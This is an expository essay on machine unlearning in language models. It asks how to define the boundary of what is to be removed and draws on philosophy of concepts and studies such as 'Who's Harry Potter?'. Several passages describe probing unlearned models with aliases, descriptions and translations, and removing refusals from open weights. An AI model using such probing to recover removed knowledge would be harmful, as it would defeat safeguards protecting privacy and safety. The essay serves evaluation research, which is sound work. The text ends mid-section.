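# How to Individuate a Concept or Capability So That It Can Be Removed from a Model

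## What it means to remove something from a model, and why the target needs a boundary

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it has learned. The thing to be removed, called the target, may be a person, a book, an event, a concept or a dangerous skill. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text.

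People want things removed from models for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. Since 2018, Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has let individuals demand, with some exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take this "right to be forgotten" to cover trained models as well, although Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still open to debate. Copyright holders want models to stop reproducing songs and books. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models, and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in.

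### No entry to delete

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts slightly with each batch of text. The same weights are used for every subject, so what the model has learned about the horror novelist Stephen King is not stored separately from the rest of American fiction. As a result, Cooper and colleagues write, there is "no way to cleanly identify, target, and delete" a contained piece of information from the parameters.

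Because weights are shared, learning one thing can also disturb another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained facts into a model one after another. As later facts were added, the model became unable to answer any test question about some of the earlier ones. More than two thirds of the failed answers gave the newest fact instead. Yet where training had repeated a plain statement of the earlier fact, that statement kept about 69% of its gain in log-probability (a measure of how likely a text is under the model). A model's failure to answer questions about a subject is therefore weak evidence that its knowledge of the subject is gone.

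Builders can avoid some of this by design. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined a model that looks up facts in an outside database. In each of 12,228 trials, they deleted a fact together with all its aliases. With the database switched off, the model produced the deleted answer about once in a thousand trials, so very little had leaked into the weights. With the database on, it still reached the answer in 0.7% of cases on the standard database, and in 13.6% on versions they had deliberately filled with paraphrases. For example, if the entry for the capital of the United States is deleted, an entry on the seat of its government still leads to Washington, so even with a well-organized database, someone has to decide which entries make up the fact.

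### Say what goes, change the model, check the result

Removing something from a model takes three steps: specifying what to remove, changing the model, and checking the result. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists seven stages, but the extra ones mostly concern copies of the information outside the model and repeat checks after later updates.

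Researchers usually specify what to remove from a model with two collections of texts or questions. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Most research starts with a given forget set, but real requests may not come with one, as Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. Suppose someone asks a model's owner to stop it reciting "Never Gonna Give You Up". The researchers found pieces of the song in at least 147 documents of a single training corpus, including a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a food review's remarks about a sandwich. They then used a standard keyword search to choose the forget set for fifty works and ran one fixed unlearning method on the result. Across six models, the number of requested passages that a model could reproduce fell by 21% on average, while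 the number from works that nobody had asked about fell by 23%.

For changing the model there is a large toolkit, in which five methods keep recurring:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that its texts become less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation does much the same, but eases off on each example as the model becomes less likely to produce it.
- Representation misdirection alters the weights so that forget-set texts drive the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, while retain-set texts produce the activity they did before.
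- Refusal training teaches the model to reply to questions about the target by saying that it cannot answer.
- Data filtering takes the relevant texts out before training starts, so that the model never learns from them.

Removal can fail in two opposite ways, and a test has to check for both. In under-forgetting, the target survives and shows up when someone asks for it in another way. In over-forgetting, the model also loses knowledge outside the target. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) show both in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, using the Challenger disaster, in which an American space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986. They reduced the event to 25 facts and asked about each one directly, in reverse (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?) and indirectly, without naming the shuttle.

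When asked directly, a small Llama model knew 92% of the facts about the Challenger disaster. The researchers first trained it to forget them in a common way, with direct questions about the disaster as the forget set and questions on related topics as the retain set. After representation misdirection, the model could give only 4% of the facts when asked directly, but 80% when indirect questions were also counted, and reversed questions recovered all of them. The training also damaged other knowledge. The original model could answer 44% of a set of questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight, but after four of the six methods tried, it could answer none. Most of the methods also left the model unable to say which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger".

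Peleg and colleagues explain this by saying the retain set defines the effective forget set. If the word "Challenger" occurs only in examples marked for forgetting, nothing in the training separates the word from the accident. Including other facts about the shuttle and other uses of the word in the retain set improved forgetting for every method except representation misdirection. They conclude that unlearning without a fine-grained boundary is "ill-defined". The comparison used one topic and one small model, so the exact figures may not hold for other topics or models, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

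Listing facts one by one has the reverse problem. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes gradient ascent on only some of the facts that a model knew about an entity. The model forgot the listed facts quickly, but it forgot the omitted ones only as fast as the material it was supposed to keep. Together, the two experiments suggest that forgetting can spread to text that shares a word with the target and still fail to spread to other facts about the same subject, which is roughly the opposite of what a requester would hope for.

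### Three targets and where their edges lie

These cases lack a rule of individuation, which specifies what belongs to a thing and when two descriptions pick out the same thing. The Challenger disaster is about as favourable a target as one could find, with a date and a short list of facts, but it still required a decision about whether the shuttle's earlier flights belonged to it.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the unlearning benchmark *RWKU* on 200 famous people, partly because they thought such targets have a clear boundary. Their sample request is "Forgetting Stephen King". They drew the forget questions from passages on each person's Wikipedia page, and the retain questions from the pages it links to, which they filtered by popularity and with GPT-4. The name identifies the man, but what counts as part of the target depends largely on what Wikipedia's editors happened to put on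 his page rather than on a neighbouring one.

Stephen King's pen name makes it harder to say what removing him from a model should include. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) prints a model's answers before and after it unlearned King. When asked for his first novel, the model answered *Carrie* before unlearning and *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Hemingway, afterwards. When asked for his pen name, it answered Richard Bachman before and Stephen King afterwards. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has a test for telling concepts apart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), by which two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. "Stephen King is Stephen King" is uninformative, but "Stephen King is Richard Bachman" can be informative, so King and Bachman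 are two concepts by this test. If concepts are instead told apart by what they refer to, King and Bachman are one, because both names refer to the same man. Someone removing King has to choose between these rules to know whether Bachman should be removed too.

The third target is a dangerous skill, biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep it out of language models by filtering the training data. They measured it indirectly, with a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge in six areas, including dual-use virology and viral vector research. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They said they preferred to remove too much. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, had much the same worry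 but set their boundary by taxonomy instead of vocabulary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi).

### What people mean by "forget"

In *Position*, a paper against loose use of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) collect requests that sound simple but have unclear scope. "Forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of them, including their adaptations. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. "Forget bomb-making" might cover only step-by-step instructions, or also a good deal of chemistry.

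*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) had already argued that researchers underspecify the scope of unlearning. It attributed part of the problem to cases like Paris, because deciding which examples fall inside the target requires working out which facts imply which others.

Yoon and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of policy, in which whoever runs the application decides what the model should do. That seems right for King's novels, where no fact about the model could settle the question, but it is incomplete for Paris. A model that keeps both "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France" has enough information to reconstruct the deleted fact. An operator is free to delete that fact and keep the other two, but the deletion probably won't last.

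The same paper sorts work called "unlearning" by its intent. Deletion aims to remove the influence of specified training data, so that the model is practically indistinguishable from one that never saw them. The paper would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion alone. Suppression makes chosen outputs less likely, and includes gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. Obfuscation, which includes representation misdirection, makes the model confused or uninformative about the target. Editing overwrites one association with another. Refusal trains the model to decline. Finally, some developers leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's inputs or outputs. The groups overlap, and a single system can combine several.

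Whether a removal succeeds depends on its aim. Suppose a developer deletes King's own books from the training data and retrains. The new model may well still name *Carrie* as his first novel, because reviewers and fans wrote about it too. That answer is compatible with deletion, but it means suppression has failed. A model that refuses every question about King achieves suppression, but its refusals don't show whether his books still shaped the weights. Suppression may be enough while the developer controls the whole system. It is worth much less once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the filter or train the refusals away.

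Deletion has the clearest definition of the six, which is a fair reason to use the word strictly. But it only suits people who can identify the data they want removed. Someone who wants a person or a skill removed seldom knows which documents the model learned it from, and knowing them would not always help. Cooper and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still generate something that looks like him. They see no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim like removing "Spiderman" into a task for an algorithm. A stricter vocabulary would stop people from calling such requests deletion, but it would not define the boundaries of what they want removed.

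### What a concept is, and what a remover could act on

A request to remove a concept from a model raises the older question of what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three main views. Philosophers developed them for human thinkers, and saying that a language model has concepts in any of these senses is a further claim. Still, the target of removal would be different under each view.

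On the default view in cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation, often something like a word in an inner language, that combines with others to form thoughts. Someone who accepts this view would look inside the model for whatever represents the target and disable it. Daniel Dennett's objection to the view shows how that search could fail. It can make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that idea. If the same is true of a model's competence in weapons-related biology, there may be no single representation to find.

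On another view, a concept is an ability. To have the concept of a cat is, roughly, to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Removing the concept then means making the model unable to do this sorting and inferring, whatever remains inside it. A model that merely declines to answer still has the ability. Critics of this view say that abilities themselves need to be explained by underlying representations. This matters for removal because leftover representations could let a lost ability come back after a little retraining.

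On the remaining view, which descends from the logician Gottlob Frege, a concept is an abstract object. It is the sense of a word, or the way the word presents what it refers to. Nobody can delete a concept in this sense, because abstract objects stand outside cause and effect. Someone could still break a model's grasp of the concept, but that requires an account of what grasping it takes. Peacocke, who holds this view, adds that one concept may have different mental representations in different individuals. If the same is true of models, finding the representation in one model is no guide to what to look for in another.

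Philosophers also disagree about how much belongs to a given concept. Conceptual atomism holds that a concept's content depends on its relation to the world and not on its relations to other concepts. Molecularism ties a concept to a few related concepts, as when someone explains "chase" as "try to catch", an example from Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. Meaning holism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* describes it, treats the meanings of all the words in a language as interdependent. An atomist would say that a model could lose its concept of Stephen King without any change in what it means by "novel" or "horror", while a holist would expect those meanings to shift too, if only a little.

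## Conceptual atomism: a concept identified by what it refers to

The best-known atomist was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his "informational atomism", which starts from the idea that thinking is computation over symbols in the head. It is called "atomism" because the symbols that match single words have no internal parts, and "informational" because each of these symbols gets its content from a lawful link with something in the world. On this view, a symbol counts as the concept DOG (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) because dogs, by a law of nature, cause it to occur.

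On this view, a thinker's beliefs about dogs don't affect whether they have the concept DOG. One of Fodor's examples was George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that chairs were mental. If having a concept required the right beliefs, Berkeley must have lacked either CHAIR or MENTAL, and Fodor thought it absurd to have to say which. For an atomist, Berkeley had both concepts and held a very odd theory about chairs.

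### Gödel and Schmidt

Atomism extends the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names to other words. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kripke imagined that someone called Schmidt had really found the proof, and that Gödel had killed him and passed the work off as his own. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved arithmetic incomplete", everyone who used the name would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke judged that they would have been talking about Gödel, and saying something false when they credited him with the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to later work on whether people everywhere share that judgement.

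In Kripke's alternative, someone gives a person a name and others pick it up. The name refers to that person because the chain of use leads back to them, whatever the speakers along it believe.

### Cows, horses and fog

If a concept meant whatever reliably caused it, it would include too much. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe a foggy night on which a horse in a field looks just like a cow. Under such conditions, horses reliably make people think COW. On that account, COW would mean "cow or horse", and someone who took the horse for a cow would not be mistaken. This is known as the disjunction problem.

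Fodor's solution, asymmetric dependence, has two clauses:

1. A law connects cows with COW.
2. Any other law connecting something with COW holds only because the cow law does, while the cow law would hold without it.

Horses in fog trigger the concept COW because they look like cows. If cows stopped triggering it, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped (because the fog lifted, say), cows would still trigger it, so COW means cow.

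Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, doubt that this works even for RED, which should be an easy case. Someone who had never seen a red object might acquire RED from a bright light shining on their closed eyelids, so having the concept doesn't seem to require a link with red things. Such a link also seems insufficient, because a person whose visual system made red things look blue could see them all day and form some other concept. Keil and Wilson add that perhaps nobody can have RED without recognising that red is a colour, in which case RED is not an atom.

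Laurence and Margolis raise a difficulty that matters more for removal. People can form the concept of a grandmother whose grandchildren have mostly married dentists, but it is implausible that a law of nature ties anyone's thoughts to such women in particular. Fodor therefore limited his theory to concepts that match single words and let complex concepts get their content from their parts. "Biology that could help someone make a weapon" is a complex concept. A developer can use atomism to identify what VIRUS refers to, but to identify the dangerous skill they would still have to work out what "help" and "weapon" mean, which was the original problem.

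### Many routes to one referent

People recognise dogs because they know what dogs look like and that they bark. Fodor accepted this but regarded such knowledge as mere "engineering", which keeps the mental symbol connected to dogs but isn't part of the concept.

Laurence and Margolis call whatever maintains the connection between a concept and what it refers to a sustaining mechanism. A few concepts may depend on built-in sensory detectors, but most depend on inference. The mechanism for an animal concept typically combines information about how the animals look with a disposition to include only things that share the same underlying nature. Different mechanisms can support the same concept. A vet might identify a dog by its teeth and a toddler might identify one by its bark, but both have the concept DOG because both mechanisms connect it to dogs.

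A speaker can refer to something without being able to recognize it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about speakers who can't tell an elm from a beech. When such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches. Part of Putnam's explanation is that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever tree the experts use it for.

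Keil and Wilson question the line between a concept and its sustaining mechanisms, the structures that let a mind lock onto things in the world. They suggest that these structures may be part of the concept itself. If so, some of what a person knows about dogs is part of DOG, and atomism loses the sharp boundary that is its main attraction for anyone trying to remove a concept.

### What removing Stephen King would involve

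Identifying a concept by what it refers to gives a very clear boundary when the concept is of a person. For Stephen King, the target is whatever in the model refers to him, so nobody has to decide which facts on his Wikipedia page are really about him. The target includes his pen name, Richard Bachman, but not *Carrie*, because it is a book.

A pen name makes it harder to remove the concept of an author. Fodor came to hold that two concepts can have the same content and still be different symbols, as with the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. KING and BACHMAN would be such a pair, since Stephen King wrote as Richard Bachman. A developer who disabled one symbol could easily leave the other active.

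The larger problem is that facts about King are not part of the concept. A developer could erase all of them, including facts about his novels, and leave the concept intact. For example, the model gave *The Sun Also Rises* as King's first novel after unlearning him. On Kripke's reasoning, if its words refer at all, that answer was false of King, just as people in the Schmidt story say something false about Gödel. By the atomist's standard nothing had been removed, although someone who wanted King's bibliography out of the model might have been quite satisfied.

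The concept also survives if the model can still pick out King from any one kind of input, such as his name, his pen name, his name in Russian script or, if the model accepts images, his face. Descriptions are the most awkward kind, because "the author of *Carrie*" picks out King through the concepts AUTHOR and CARRIE, neither of which is part of the target. To stop that description from working, a developer has to remove the fact that King wrote *Carrie*, which is not part of the concept under atomism. Someone who wants a model to forget their home address will not care about this distinction, because removal has failed if the model gives the address to anyone who describes them well enough.

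### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

All this assumes that a model's words refer to things. That is open to doubt, because a model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple, so nothing seems to connect its word "apple" with apples.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference doesn't need that kind of contact. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to the mathematician. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would say nothing. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. The uses of "Peano" in a language model's training text also lead back to him. If the model belongs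 to that community too, its words refer, however little information it has about what they refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no decisive argument that models do belong. They also report that Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) concludes that chatbots refer but language models as such do not.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that deferring to other people's use of a word takes more than exposure to it. Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models cannot have such intentions, even implicit ones, because training teaches them only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The same architecture can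 process protein data or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its input as language.

They also point to shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector, or list of numbers, for the name. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of that vector, the name refers to him even when the model gives another Muhammad his credit score. A model does look up the same vector for a token each time, but its later layers mix in the surrounding text, so its internal activity can differ between the two men, which weakens this objection. The argument from intentions is harder to answer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open, but warn against requiring more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

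Neither answer helps much with removing the concept of a person from a model. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model contains no referring concept to remove, only patterns of tokens that readers interpret. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference is so easy to acquire that no removal could last. Luke acquired his concept of Peano from one sentence, so a model that had lost every trace of King could refer to him again as soon as a user typed his name.

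What a concept refers to may also depend partly on things a developer can't edit. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid called "water" looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had matching beliefs about "water" but used the word to refer to different liquids. By the same reasoning, a word could refer to different things in two models with identical weights if their training texts came from different planets.

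A developer can test whether the model still links a name, an alias, a description and a translation to the same person. This is more modest than testing what the model's concept refers to, but it captures most of what made atomism attractive and doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute.

### "Who's Harry Potter?"

*Who's Harry Potter?*, by Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023), is the early landmark in removing a concept by name. They wanted Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, to behave as if it had never read the Harry Potter books. Running training in reverse would not work, because penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mostly damage its understanding of "my name is".

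They instead worked out what an ignorant model would have predicted at each point in the text. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books and supplied a generic substitute for each, so that "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The researchers ran the original model on the translated text and recorded its scores for every possible next token. They also trained a second copy further on the books, to see which tokens this extra exposure made more likely, and marked those tokens down:

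$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha \cdot \text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

Here $v_{\text{translated}}$ holds the original model's scores on the translated text, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ holds the second copy's scores on the real text. ReLU keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero, and $\alpha$, which they set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. Finally, they trained the original model to give the top-scoring generic token when it read the real text.

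This took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the model's original training. The probability that "magic" would follow "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, dropped from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks fell only slightly. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director.

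Eldan and Russinovich's stated goal was to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, not to make the model forget the entity. They considered giving "Harry" the internal code of a generic name like "Jon", but rejected the idea because a user could swap the names in a prompt and translate the answer back. An atomist would say that they left the concept alone and targeted the beliefs around it.

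Harry Potter is also an awkward target for atomism, because no such boy exists for a symbol to respond to. The chain of use behind the name leads back to J. K. Rowling's novels. Keil and Wilson argue against Fodor that people learn many concepts that never lock onto anything in the world.

The researchers found some leaks themselves. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it could still supply "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. The researchers also suspected that the books' unusual names had made removal easier, and that non-fiction would be harder because it has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas.

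### Aliases, descriptions and other languages

They released the model and invited others to attack it. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten prompts on a home computer. Two answers named Harry Potter and two more came close, including one that identified "He Who Shall Not Be Named" as Voldemar Grunther. Asked about the word "muggle", the model mentioned the Harry Potter series but attributed it to Terry Pratchett. As with Luke, the model produced the right name but the wrong facts. Prompts that used descriptions drew out less. Asked about a boy who survived an attack by an evil wizard, the model made up a ten-year-old called Jack. The test shows that the model can still leak what it was meant to forget, but ten prompts are too few to estimate how often.

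Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the same model more systematically. They noticed that the familiarity score rises when a model produces Potter-specific terms, which the training had taught it to avoid. The unlearned model did about as well as the original on trivia questions and slightly better on short-answer ones, but it had lost familiarity with related subjects such as English mythology and the making of the films.

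The evidence on other languages is mixed. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, report that the model answered the same questions correctly in Russian, and say that Lynch and colleagues found the same. But Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model was still less familiar with the books than the original model in Spanish and Russian. They took this as a sign that the forgetting had carried over, although Llama 2 was too weak in both languages for a firm conclusion. The two findings are compatible, since a model can score worse on average and still get particular answers right. In English, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the unlearned model still generally assigned higher probability to true answers than to false ones.

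Later work on real people shows a similar gap between the name and the person. *ShadowBench* (2026) describes a model unlearning Elon Musk. After one pass through the training data, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell sharply, but the model still identified Musk from indirect clues. It stopped doing so only when its general abilities were also breaking down.

In a further test, the researchers took fifty such puzzles that a reasoning model had solved and told the model not to mention the person's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, and they concluded that the model relies on reconstructing the name. Some of the drop may come from the extra instruction, or from retesting only puzzles it had already solved. The model still solved 63% of the puzzles, which suggests that it can often identify the person without writing the name.

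An audit therefore has to try many ways of referring to the same thing. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes an audit that leaves out the person's usual name and asks about them through nicknames, stage names, descriptions and clues, with further prompts in other languages. Anyone collecting texts for a forget set faces the same problem. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training data, records whether a passage refers to someone as "Donald Trump", "the 47th president" or just "he". A search for the name would miss the last two.

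Names may also be the easier part to remove. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent disrupted a model's predictions of proper nouns more than its predictions of common nouns, which carry much of the information about a person in a text. A developer who uses that method and checks only for the name could end up with a model that no longer identifies the person but can still reveal a good deal about them.

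## Inferential role: a concept identified by a chosen set of inferences

Inferential role semantics identifies a concept by the inferences it takes part in. This fits what most people want from removal better than atomism does, since they usually care more about what a model can say and work out about something than about whether it can still refer to it. But every concept takes part in an enormous number of inferences, so someone has to choose which ones count.

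### From "and" to "kill"

The word "and" is the theory's best case, because two rules seem to fix its meaning. The introduction rule lets someone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" conclude "it is raining and it is cold". The elimination rule lets someone who accepts the combined sentence conclude either half. Anyone who reasons by both rules seems to have the concept, whatever else they believe. Someone who accepted the combined sentence but refused to conclude that it was raining would probably mean something else by "and".

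Most words have no such tidy rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "kill" as an example of a word that molecularists tie to a few others, here "cause" and "die". If Brutus killed Caesar, then Caesar died and Brutus caused his death. The reverse doesn't always hold. In an old example from linguistics, a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, the gun jams in a shootout and the sheriff dies. The gunsmith caused the sheriff's death but didn't kill him, so "cause" and "die" leave out part of what "kill" means.

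People who hear of a killing also infer that someone has probably committed a crime and that the police will investigate. Molecularists want to keep these inferences out of the concept, because a person who thought killing was legal would be wrong about the law but would still know what "kill" means. They therefore need to distinguish constitutive inferences, which a thinker must be disposed to make in order to have the concept, from ordinary beliefs about killing. Without this distinction, everything anyone believes about killing could count as part of the meaning of "kill", and molecularism would become holism.

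Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that an inferential theory suits language models. They favour a version that grounds meaning in the norms of a community of language users, so it can stay neutral on whether a model has intentions. This neutrality would avoid Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main objection to reference, but the theory doesn't specify which inferences belong to a concept.

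### Quine's objection

If the step from "Brutus killed Caesar" to "Caesar died" is part of what "kill" means, then "anyone who has been killed has died" is true because of what its words mean. Philosophers call such sentences analytic, and sentences whose truth depends on the facts synthetic. The usual example of an analytic sentence is "bachelors are unmarried". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* notes that denying an analytic sentence seems very like contradicting oneself, and that philosophers dispute whether the distinction is real.

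The best-known attack on analyticity is W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Suppose someone explains that "bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Quine asked what makes them synonyms. Dictionaries don't, because they only report how people already use the words. Two expressions can also be interchangeable in ordinary sentences without being synonyms. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, so swapping them never makes a true ordinary sentence false, but they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the sentences separates them, since an animal could have had a heart and no kidneys. But Quine thought that nobody could explain this use of "necessarily" without relying on analyticity, which was what needed explaining.

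Quine also argued that experience never tests a sentence on its own. When a prediction fails, scientists can give up the theory, blame an instrument or, in an extreme case, revise their logic. People can hold on to any sentence if they change enough others, and no sentence is safe from revision. He pictured beliefs as a web with logic near the centre and observations at the edge. In this web, the belief that killing involves dying is more central than the belief that killing is a crime, but it isn't a different kind of belief.

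According to a Sacramento State teaching outline, *Two Dogmas of Empiricism by W.V. Quine*, Quine objected that the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements rests on notions, such as meaning, that themselves need justifying. He was not complaining about borderline cases; the outline quotes his verdict that "a boundary between analytic and synthetic statements simply has not been drawn". According to Bealer's *Analyticity* (1998), scepticism about the distinction prevailed even though several prominent philosophers rejected Quine's arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes philosophers as increasingly hopeful about a workable version of the distinction, but still divided.

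### Attempts to redraw the line

Michael Devitt answers that molecularists never needed the distinction Quine attacked. Quine's main target was the idea that people can know some truths without evidence. Devitt thinks certain inferences can constitute a word's meaning even if nobody can identify them by reflection alone. To identify them, one has to ask which properties of a word matter when people explain someone's behaviour by what that person thinks, or use someone's beliefs as a guide to the world.

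Christopher Peacocke, whose test separated King from Bachman, gives each concept a possession condition, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find inferences by its introduction and elimination rules compelling without deriving them from anything else.

Paul Boghossian agrees with Quine that no sentence is true purely because of its meaning, but unlike Quine, he holds that understanding a sentence can be enough to justify believing it. On his account, people give a word like "and" its meaning partly by treating certain inferences as valid, and this entitles them to make those inferences.

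David Chalmers responds to Quine's claim that people can revise any sentence. If people stopped accepting "bachelors are unmarried", they might have changed their minds about bachelors or started using the word differently. Chalmers proposes to distinguish these cases by asking someone in advance how likely the sentence would be, given certain evidence. If that person is fully rational, learns exactly that evidence and then reaches a different verdict, the meaning must have changed. So even if people can revise any sentence, there may still be sentences that nobody could rationally reject without changing their meaning.

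Timothy Williamson doubts that constitutive inferences exist, because a competent speaker can reject any inference proposed as one. He imagines a man called Peter who thinks that "every F is a G" is true only if there are some Fs. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist, so he rejects even "every vixen is a vixen". Peter still speaks English, and other people can argue with him in it. In a real case, the logician Vann McGee has published what he considers a counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A", and nobody concludes that he doesn't understand "if".

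Defenders can reply that Peter and McGee are still inclined to make the inference but override that inclination because of a theory. This reply is plausible for "if", but it makes having a concept depend on an inclination that a person may never act on. Boghossian and Williamson were still debating this in their joint 2020 book.

Williamson's point implies that one lost inference is weak evidence that a concept has been removed. A model that no longer infers "died" from "killed" may have lost the concept, or it may just have a false belief about killing. Even if the molecularists are right, their view would not help much with removing dangerous skills. The inferences that most plausibly constitute "virus", such as that a virus is an infectious agent and multiplies inside cells, are in school textbooks. The knowledge that worries developers consists of beliefs about particular viruses, which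 molecularists would not count as part of the concept. And the Gödel example suggests that a name like "Stephen King" may have no constitutive inferences at all. Developers who want to define a concept by its inferences therefore have to choose which inferences to include.

### One entity and every fact about it

A simple choice is to include every fact that mentions the target. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, by Yamashita and colleagues at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, does this with triplets. A triplet records a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The concept of Harry Potter is then the set of all the model's triplets in which he is the subject or the object. The researchers call this set $U^{(t)}$ and define removal as follows:

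$$\forall x \in \mathcal{V}^*,\ \forall (s,r,o) \in U^{(t)}:\quad (s,r,o) \notin g(x)\ \Rightarrow\ (s,r,o) \notin g\big(\text{Concat}\{x, \text{LLM}(x)\}\big)$$

Here $x$ is any prompt written in the model's vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's answer, and $g$ is a procedure that extracts triplets from text, for which the paper suggests GPT-4o. If the prompt doesn't contain a fact about the target, the prompt and answer together must not contain it. A model that replies "Harry Potter" when a user asks who defeated Voldemort breaks this rule, because the question and answer together contain the triplet. The model may still repeat a fact that the user has supplied.

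Nobody can check every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues tested two narrower requirements. Node unlearning requires that the model not name the target when a prompt describes it. They measured this by blanking out a person's name in that person's Wikipedia article and asking the model to fill it in. Edge unlearning requires that the model not supply a fact when given the target's name and the relation, as in "Where did Harry Potter study?" They measured this by turning entries from Wikidata, a public database, into sentences with the answer missing. They counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so both scores started at 100%.

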